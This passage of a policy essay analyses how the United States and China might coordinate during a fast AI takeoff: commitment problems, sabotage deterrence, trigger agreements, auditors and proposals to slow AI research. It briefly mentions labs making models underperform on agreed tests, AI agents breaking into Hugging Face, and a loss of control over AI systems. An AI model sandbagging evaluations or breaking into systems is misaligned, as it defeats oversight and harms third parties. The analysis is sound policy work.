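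The war that follows a jump of 0.5 is bad for A too, because A can expect only 0.3 from it. If A took 0.2 each year instead, it would get 0.4 in total and B would get 1.6, so both would be better off than if they fought. But next year A could get 0.6 by fighting, so B has no reason to believe that A will settle for 0.2 then.

### The same shift in smaller steps

Suppose A's chance of winning still rises from 0.2 to 0.7 over the two years, but in three equal steps six months apart. Each half-year is worth 0.5. The table shows a deal that works.

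| Half-year | A's chance of winning | What A could expect from fighting then | A's share under the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A never gains by breaking this deal, because what it would still receive is always at least as much as it could win. B gets 1.55 in total, slightly more than the 1.5 it could expect from fighting at the start. The shift in power is just as large as before, but A's demands now grow slowly enough for B to accept each one.

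Powell describes a similar pattern in bargaining over territory. Two states can avoid war as long as each concession shifts power only a little, but they may fight over territory, such as a mountain pass, that would shift a lot of power at once. Full automation of AI research might also cause a large, sudden shift in power.

Whether a shift counts as a step or a jump depends on how quickly A and B can agree on new terms. If A's chance of winning rises by 0.5 while diplomats are still arranging a meeting, the rise is a jump for A and B, even if it is gradual. Negotiation tools could therefore turn one big jump into several smaller steps by letting A and B revise their deal more often, a benefit not included in the earlier schedules.

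Fast progress doesn't shift power between A and B if both speed up equally, but it can turn a lead of a few months into a large gap. In the example where the pace goes to infinity after 20 months, suppose that B follows the same path as A, three months behind. After a year, A is ahead by about six months of progress, measured at the starting pace. After 18 months, the gap is 18 months of progress, and a month later it is 28. Nobody knows how much such a gap would change the odds in a conflict, and it would shrink if A's progress levelled off before B's.

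### How far to trust the example

The limit of 0.4 could be too high or too low, depending on its assumptions. If a conflict settled the distant future as well, B would care less about what A gave it this year, and a smaller jump would rule out a deal. In Powell's version, the bargaining never ends and a war destroys a fixed fraction of everything. If that fraction is a fifth, the limit for patient governments is 0.25.

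Higher costs of fighting make a deal easier. If a conflict cost each side 0.3, a deal would be possible as long as A's chance of winning jumped by no more than 0.8. A chance that starts at 0.2 can't rise by more than that, so no jump would rule out a deal. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a full war could cost them far more than 0.3. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Fearon argues that advanced AI won't remove this mutual vulnerability. An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe, so B may still attack if it wrongly expects that A will soon be able to disarm it.

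B also has options short of war, such as hacking A's data centres. B would lose less from these than from a war, which makes them more tempting, but they would only delay A. The example also leaves out allies, domestic politics and disagreement about the odds.

Fearon mentions that the rising side could avoid the commitment problem by limiting its own strength, so that its rival has no reason to attack. A cap on AI research would do this. A wouldn't have to promise to use overwhelming power kindly, because it would not be acquiring that power. B would still need to catch A breaking the cap before A gained a large lead, so the commitment problem makes verification more important.

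### Racing, sabotage and reassurance

A country that leads in AI and expects to win may not want even a modest agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, a *War on the Rocks* article, Daley (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, so both could keep developing AI with less fear of surprise. Daley thinks this appeals to both only if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Otherwise the leading country would lose by giving a warning that the other would welcome.

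A fast takeoff makes a lasting monopoly easier to imagine. This moves A and B closer to the prisoner's dilemma in the opening example, where evidence from an auditor doesn't by itself change A's choice. Daley likewise argues that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists.

Rivals often keep their promises because they will have to deal with each other again. Fearon illustrates how this can fail with two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and the victim couldn't retaliate. If a few months of cheating could give one rival a permanent advantage, the other can't rely on punishing it later.

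B might threaten to act first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). They warn that an advantage gained during a tenfold speed-up might last, which would make governments more willing to take risks.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests treating fully autonomous AI research as a line that a rival must not cross. Critics object that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the gap at months to years, which leaves plenty of time to respond. But a government has that time only if it notices the crossing promptly, and the delay in noticing could use up most of those months. A government that knows its information is out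 of date might strike early to be safe, possibly against a lab that hasn't crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility encourages early or mistaken attacks, but they attribute this to the race itself and want more transparency to reduce the danger.

Sabotage could also slow both sides down, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes, and so leave more time for coordination. But if labs protected themselves well against hacking, a threat to stop them would have to rely on missiles, which is much more dangerous. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring rapid change and a lasting advantage to whoever develops it first.

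A could try to reassure B instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The usual method is to make a sacrifice that an aggressive government would not make. But an aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would make the same sacrifice. A large deposit that A would forfeit by breaking its word might work better, though AI could make A so rich that losing the deposit hardly mattered. A's next president might also want different things.

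AI systems that refuse to help with domination would be stronger evidence. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and B would have to check that A had no hidden systems and that every later model refused too. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which B isn't sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that A will get one or that A would abuse it. A would then only have to lower B's fear enough to make an attack unattractive.

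### Who would gain the power

The size of the shift also depends on what drives the takeoff. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) compares three cases. If better software is enough, power goes to whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, which could be one country, most likely the United States, or even one company. If progress also requires better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands become important because of their place in the supply chain. If progress requires many more chip factories, China and the Gulf states could play a large part, and power would be spread most widely.

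The software case is the hardest for B, since A's lead could grow fastest when A depends least on anyone else. But Davidson and colleagues also find it fairly plausible that a software explosion would fade early and give way to slower, industrial growth. China's industrial strength might then let it catch up. If B expected that, it would have less reason to attack, provided A couldn't make its advantage permanent first.

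### How speed could help a deal

A fast takeoff may also make both governments fear the same thing. Shared fear after the Cuban Missile Crisis helped produce the 1963 test ban. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds shared dangers such as AI misuse and misalignment to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

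In the prisoner's dilemma version of the opening example, let s be A's estimate of the probability that B will go slowly, so that racing is worth 1 + 3s to A and going slowly is worth 3s. Now suppose that any race has a 50% chance of ending with AI systems that nobody controls, which is worth 0 to everyone. This halves the value of racing, so A prefers to go slowly once s is above one third. An auditor that raised s from 0.2 to 0.9 would now switch A from racing to going slowly. Fearon thinks two states would seldom fail to cooperate if their only problem were being sure of each other.

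However, the fear of losing control has to be strong. If A puts the chance of losing control at 25% or less, it still races whatever B does. A leader who trusts the lab's safety work might well put it that low. And if B's greatest fear is A's victory, more fear gives B more reason to race or attack.

Concentration could make talks simpler. If only a few labs in two countries matter, A and B don't need 128 governments to agree. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, propose a small "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join partly to keep access to valuable markets. But concentration also makes A's lead more dangerous to B, and if one company pulled far enough ahead, nobody else would have much to offer it in a deal.

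Not knowing who will win can also favour a deal. Suppose a race gives the winner 0.9 of the future and the loser 0.1, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If A and B have equal chances of winning, the race is worth 0.4 to each. An agreement that keeps them level is worth 0.5 to each, so both should sign. If A comes to believe it has an 80% chance of winning, the race is worth 0.59 to A, and A refuses. B could offer A a larger share, but then B would have to trust A not to take more later.

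This works only if the uncertainty is shared. If A secretly knows that its newest system is far ahead, B can't tell a fair offer from a trap. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity about rivals' abilities is the main danger, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Transparency seems the more useful half of Kreps's proposal, but it doesn't naturally go with speed, since a lab in a hurry has little reason to show its rivals what it has found.

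## Preparing early and slowing the takeoff

A and B can do the slow work before the window opens, or they can slow AI progress so that the window lasts longer. Each government can do much of the early work alone, but it has to start before most people feel any urgency. Slowing AI progress could gain far more time, but the largest slowdowns depend on the kind of agreement that A and B have little time to reach.

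### What they can finish in advance

In the middle schedule, A and B need about 30 months to get from the first alarm to a trusted auditor, even with AI's help. The next table gives guesses of how much of that time they could save by preparing early, without signing anything.

| Step | Months unprepared | Months prepared | What they prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the danger | 3.3 | 1.3 | Regular reports from labs on the pace of research |
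| Opening talks | 5.1 | 1.1 | A standing working group |
| Agreeing terms | 8.1 | 3.1 | Draft texts with the definitions settled |
| Inspecting and installing | 7.5 | 2.5 | Trained inspectors; taps and meters already fitted |
| Testing and trusting the auditor | 5.7 | 3.7 | Cleared staff, secure computers and a bank of forged records |
| **Total** | **29.7** | **11.7** | |

The prepared schedule fits into the 14-month window that a two-year lead gives at m = 1, but not into the seven-month window at m = 2. It also depends on both governments applying the agreement from the day they sign it. If the auditor has to wait a year for domestic approval, the total rises to about 21 months. Asking legislatures early for authority to accept inspections could therefore save more time than anything in the table.

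Draft texts already exist. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a full treaty, because leaders who suddenly want to act will need measures they can adopt quickly. Negotiators could settle definitions, inspection rights and voting rules now, since these stay usable longer than numerical limits, and fill in the numbers at the end.

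Data-centre owners could fit network taps and power meters before any treaty exists. At first the devices would serve the owners' security teams, and A and B could later agree on who else may read the records. A government could make the equipment a condition of a building permit or a grid connection.

Governments could shorten delays like the Pentagon's wait for ChatGPT by approving the secure computers and the test procedure in advance, so that a new model only has to pass the test. They could also give a few hundred inspectors and engineers security clearances now.

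To test the auditor, experts on each side could forge research records and keep half of them secret, so that neither side could train an auditor to recognise only the known forgeries.

### Agreements that wait for a trigger

A and B could also sign an agreement now that takes effect only when a stated event happens. Neither would have to give anything up when signing, and neither would yet know who will be ahead when the limits start. With the terms settled, A and B would only have to confirm the event, inspect and test the auditor. On the prepared figures, this takes 7.5 months, slightly longer than the seven-month window, but only 3.8 months if they don't wait for the auditor.

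Governments have tried this before with flu vaccine. Several European countries had contracts that took effect when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. When it did so in June 2009, the orders went ahead at once. The pandemic turned out to be mild, several governments cancelled part of their orders, and critics accused the WHO of loosening its description of a pandemic shortly before declaring one.

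The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a different kind of trigger, known as snapback. If one party complained that Iran was breaking the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. A and B could similarly have limits on AI research start automatically unless both agree to wait, but the Iranian case suggests that such a procedure can't make a government accept the result.

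The harder problem is choosing a measurement that both sides accept. Suppose the limits start when AI progress reaches twice the reference pace. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was almost exactly twice that pace, but its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the scores. Each side's lawyers could pick an analysis that suited them, so the agreement would have to name the method and the analyst beforehand. Labs could also make their models underperform on the chosen tests.

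Several indicators would be harder to manipulate than one. Suppose each of three indicators has an 80% chance of detecting a real acceleration and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the limits start when at least two indicate an acceleration, the chance of detection rises to about 90% and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3%. This assumes the indicators fail independently, but a lab that falsified one would probably falsify the others.

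The threshold also has to be low enough to leave time for a response. In the accelerating example, progress reaches twice the starting pace in month 10, with ten months left. If measuring takes three months, seven remain. If it takes a year, as METR's work did, the result comes out two months too late. With a threshold of five times the starting pace, even a three-month measurement would leave only one month. A low threshold will produce more false alarms, so the first response should be a small step, such as extra inspections.

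The United States and China might look for a political definition instead. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that they define what counts as a "genuine security threat" that would require both to slow down. The phrase comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted such threats kept separate from ordinary technological competition. The two countries might be able to agree on a narrow definition, but if it covered only visible disasters, it would miss a speedup in AI research that has not yet caused one.

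### Seeing what happens inside the labs

Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, make the most detailed proposals for this kind of early work. They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to send standardised reports to officials and outside auditors. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

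The reports would show how much of a lab's research AI does, how quickly its algorithms improve, and how it divides its spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Economists need that spending breakdown to estimate r. Companies would also report how they supervise AI researchers and how they decide whether to give them more work.

Reports can be wrong, so Chan and colleagues also suggest testing models before a company uses them internally, or permanently placing outsiders inside some companies. American regulators already do something similar with nuclear plants and banks.

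They also want institutions to respond faster. Governments would write emergency plans, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and learn to use AI safely in their own decisions. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to build, so this work has to begin before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

The need to start early also makes the work hard to fund, as the small grants for verification hardware suggest. The public is already worried. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good. But the Center for American Progress warns that key groups may not work on pacing until Washington or Beijing treats it as at least possible. Until then, the best-funded preparations will probably be those that already have paying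 customers, such as taps that protect a data centre from thieves.

### How much time slowing would gain

A cap on AI progress limits m directly, which lengthens the window, for example the one that opens at m = 2 with a two-year lead.

| What happens to the pace | Window |
|---|---|
| It keeps accelerating | 7 months |
| A cap holds it at m = 2 | 12 months |
| A cap cuts it to m = 1 | 24 months |
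| A cap cuts it to m = 0.5 | 48 months |

Stopping the acceleration alone adds five months, just enough for the prepared schedule of 11.7 months. The unprepared schedule requires a pace of about 0.8, or 40% of the speed METR estimated for Anthropic. A and B can therefore accept a much looser cap if they prepare.

A complete pause lengthens the window by as long as the pause lasts if the auditor is ready when the pause begins. If the auditor isn't ready, the pause also delays the models it needs, unless engineers can finish the auditor with existing models.

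### What the main proposals would limit

MIRI's draft is the strictest. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two well-known open models of 2025, took about four and five times the upper limit, so the draft would stop new training well short of the frontier. People could keep using existing models.

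Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them could finish a run of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

Better algorithms would gradually make such limits ineffective, so the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can do useful research with few chips. MIRI hopes that the agreement could last for decades. It also says that political support doesn't yet exist and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

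*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes slowing AI progress instead of halting it. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal between the United States and China, and in 2040 with one. Once the two countries can audit nearly all of each other's chips, they set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, so they choose m instead of leaving it to the companies. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would hold the ceiling at about the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. AIs at that level would then spend years working on how to make more powerful systems safe.

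Plan A's deadline comes from three risks that grow with time. Deals between rivals collapse, as New START and the Iran deal did. Chips and algorithms improve until dangerous AI development fits in a university laboratory. A cheating government could also use hidden chips, which the project estimates at 1.5% of the total. It calculates that a hidden effort of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Under the growth formula used earlier, with λ at 1, the hidden effort would take 67 times as long as one with all the chips, which turns 20 months into about 110 years. The decade is the safer figure because a hidden effort could copy ideas from open ones.

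Other proposals aim only at automated AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may grow in a given period, or giving officials a way to pause particular research workloads in a data centre. These limits would not affect most of the economy's use of AI if inspectors could tell AI research from ordinary coding. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter doesn't specify a mechanism.

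Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, calls for a coordinated slowdown but is even vaguer about how much time the slowdown should gain. It describes a future in which progress stalls, which would give governments the most time to adapt, but calls it unlikely.

### The White House Accord

One arrangement already under way is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

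The Accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the six companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI, agreed to the dates below, which Stan (2026) gives in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
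| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

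It could still help A and B prepare. By January, outside auditors should be working with all six companies, and an auditor who is already there could measure the pace of research sooner than one who has to negotiate access. This could shorten the recognition lag only if the auditors measured how much research AI does and told somebody outside the company, and the published commitments include neither step.

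The Accord may also be useful in talks with Beijing. It will soon give Washington a partial answer to the Chinese broadcaster, which asked in its post why China should accept limits before the United States had put its own companies through third-party audits.

### Slowing needs the coordination it is meant to make time for

The largest slowdowns require A and B to agree, inspect and trust each other, which are the steps they lack time for. Governments and companies both describe the trap. According to Axios, AI's builders increasingly think a slowdown may be needed, but no lab can afford to brake alone. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." (Center for American Progress points out that he was assuming China would refuse to cooperate.)

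**A few companies could slow down first.** Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also paused training after its own incidents. Both companies largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, so a lab can evidently pause briefly without falling behind.

A group of companies can pause for about as long as the first company outside the group needs to catch up. If the three leading labs are two months apart and a fourth is five months behind the slowest of them, the three can pause together for about five months. They would also need legal protection, because competition law may treat rivals who agree to hold back products as a cartel. Anthropic has asked for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as verifiable.

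**A state could restrict its own AI companies faster than it could negotiate a treaty.** Washington has already done so. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But these restrictions limited who could get the models. To slow a software intelligence explosion, a government would have to limit how a lab uses its models internally, including ones it never sells.

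MIRI's draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The figure dates from November 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models are four months behind the leading closed ones, and many of the best open models are Chinese. If Chinese labs learn partly by copying American models, they would catch up more slowly during a pause, because they would have nothing new to copy.

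**A and B could begin with a short, crude pause.** They could switch off and seal a large share of their chips and let inspectors count them, as described earlier, then use the pause to build better verification. A short pause needs less trust than a permanent one because there is less to gain by cheating. If the first pause lasts one month and B cheats throughout without being detected, B gains one month of progress at its current pace. At ten times the reference pace, B would gain ten months of progress as measured at the reference pace, so A and B should try this while progress is still fairly slow.

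Each of these steps could lead to the next, provided it gains at least as much time as the next one takes to arrange. MIRI estimates that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would last a couple of years before another country caught up. Plan A's verification technology needs one to two years, so it could just about be ready in time.

The step before that is the weak one. A pause by the United States alone gains four to six months. An unprepared crude deal with China would take about 21 months from the start of that pause (5.1 to open talks, 8.1 to agree terms and 7.5 to inspect). A prepared one would take 6.7 months, which is still slightly too long. If A and B had already signed a trigger agreement, only the 2.5 months of inspection would remain. Preparation can therefore break the circle, but only if A and B do the diplomatic work before either needs to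 slow down.

A would also give up its lead by pausing. That might make B less afraid of A and more willing to sign, but A would have less to offer in return. Monitoring also gives neither side a reason to keep the deal as power shifts, as Friedman objects. A crude pause only keeps that shift small while A and B look for terms that would give them both a reason to keep the deal.

### Objections to slowing down

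If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would mean more deaths in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lose 30 million lives. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would have to cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by almost four. MIRI says that many experts put the risk from AI at around 10%. Someone who accepts that figure and believes the time would make AI much safer could justify a long delay, while someone who puts the risk at 1% could justify only a short one.

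Supporters of Plan A reply that most of the benefits would still arrive. An Astral Codex Ten essay predicts triple-digit annual growth under the plan and a cure for cancer by about 2035. These predictions come from a scenario the essay calls a "pleasant fantasy", so they reflect supporters' hopes more than what a slowdown would bring. MIRI's stricter draft would give up more of these benefits, and it lists the lost AI capabilities among its drawbacks.

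A government that can slow AI research can also misuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules could let it slow every company except one it favours. The Pentagon's illegal action against Anthropic showed that this danger is real. The Center for American Progress describes the current American system for releasing frontier models as secret, de facto licensing, and people have sued to make the rules public. Published limits that apply to every company above the same threshold, with a right of appeal, would make favouritism easier to catch. But a fast takeoff also threatens checks on power, because one company or agency could end up with AI far better than anyone else's.

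A partial agreement can achieve less if rivals refuse to slow down. Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept a deal because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Beijing may also fear that a hurried American lab will lose control of a model. But neither motive has yet led China to accept a limit on its own labs. Plan A therefore includes a threat. thezvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan relies partly on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal failed. The threat might deter cheating, but it brings back the risk that someone strikes by mistake.

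The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the more practical complaint that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what every chip is doing, but gives no procedure for deciding what the chips may do. A shared ceiling needs an agreed test of capability and a rule for raising it, so it has the same measurement problem as a trigger. A and B could agree in advance to raise the ceiling by a fixed step each quarter unless both vote otherwise, but they would still argue about the test.

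A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in AI development when it ends. If factories keep making chips while labs pause training, the labs can start much larger training runs the day the pause ends. Raising the limit on the size of training runs in steps would spread that jump over time.

Some people would rather speed up the tools than slow everything else. Doing so avoids the circularity, because one group can do it alone, and it gives up none of AI's other benefits.

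In the seven-month example, though, an auditor that arrives three months earlier extends the window only to ten months, while a cap that stops the acceleration extends it to twelve. Together they extend it to fifteen months, about three more than the prepared schedule requires but only half of what A and B need if they start unprepared.
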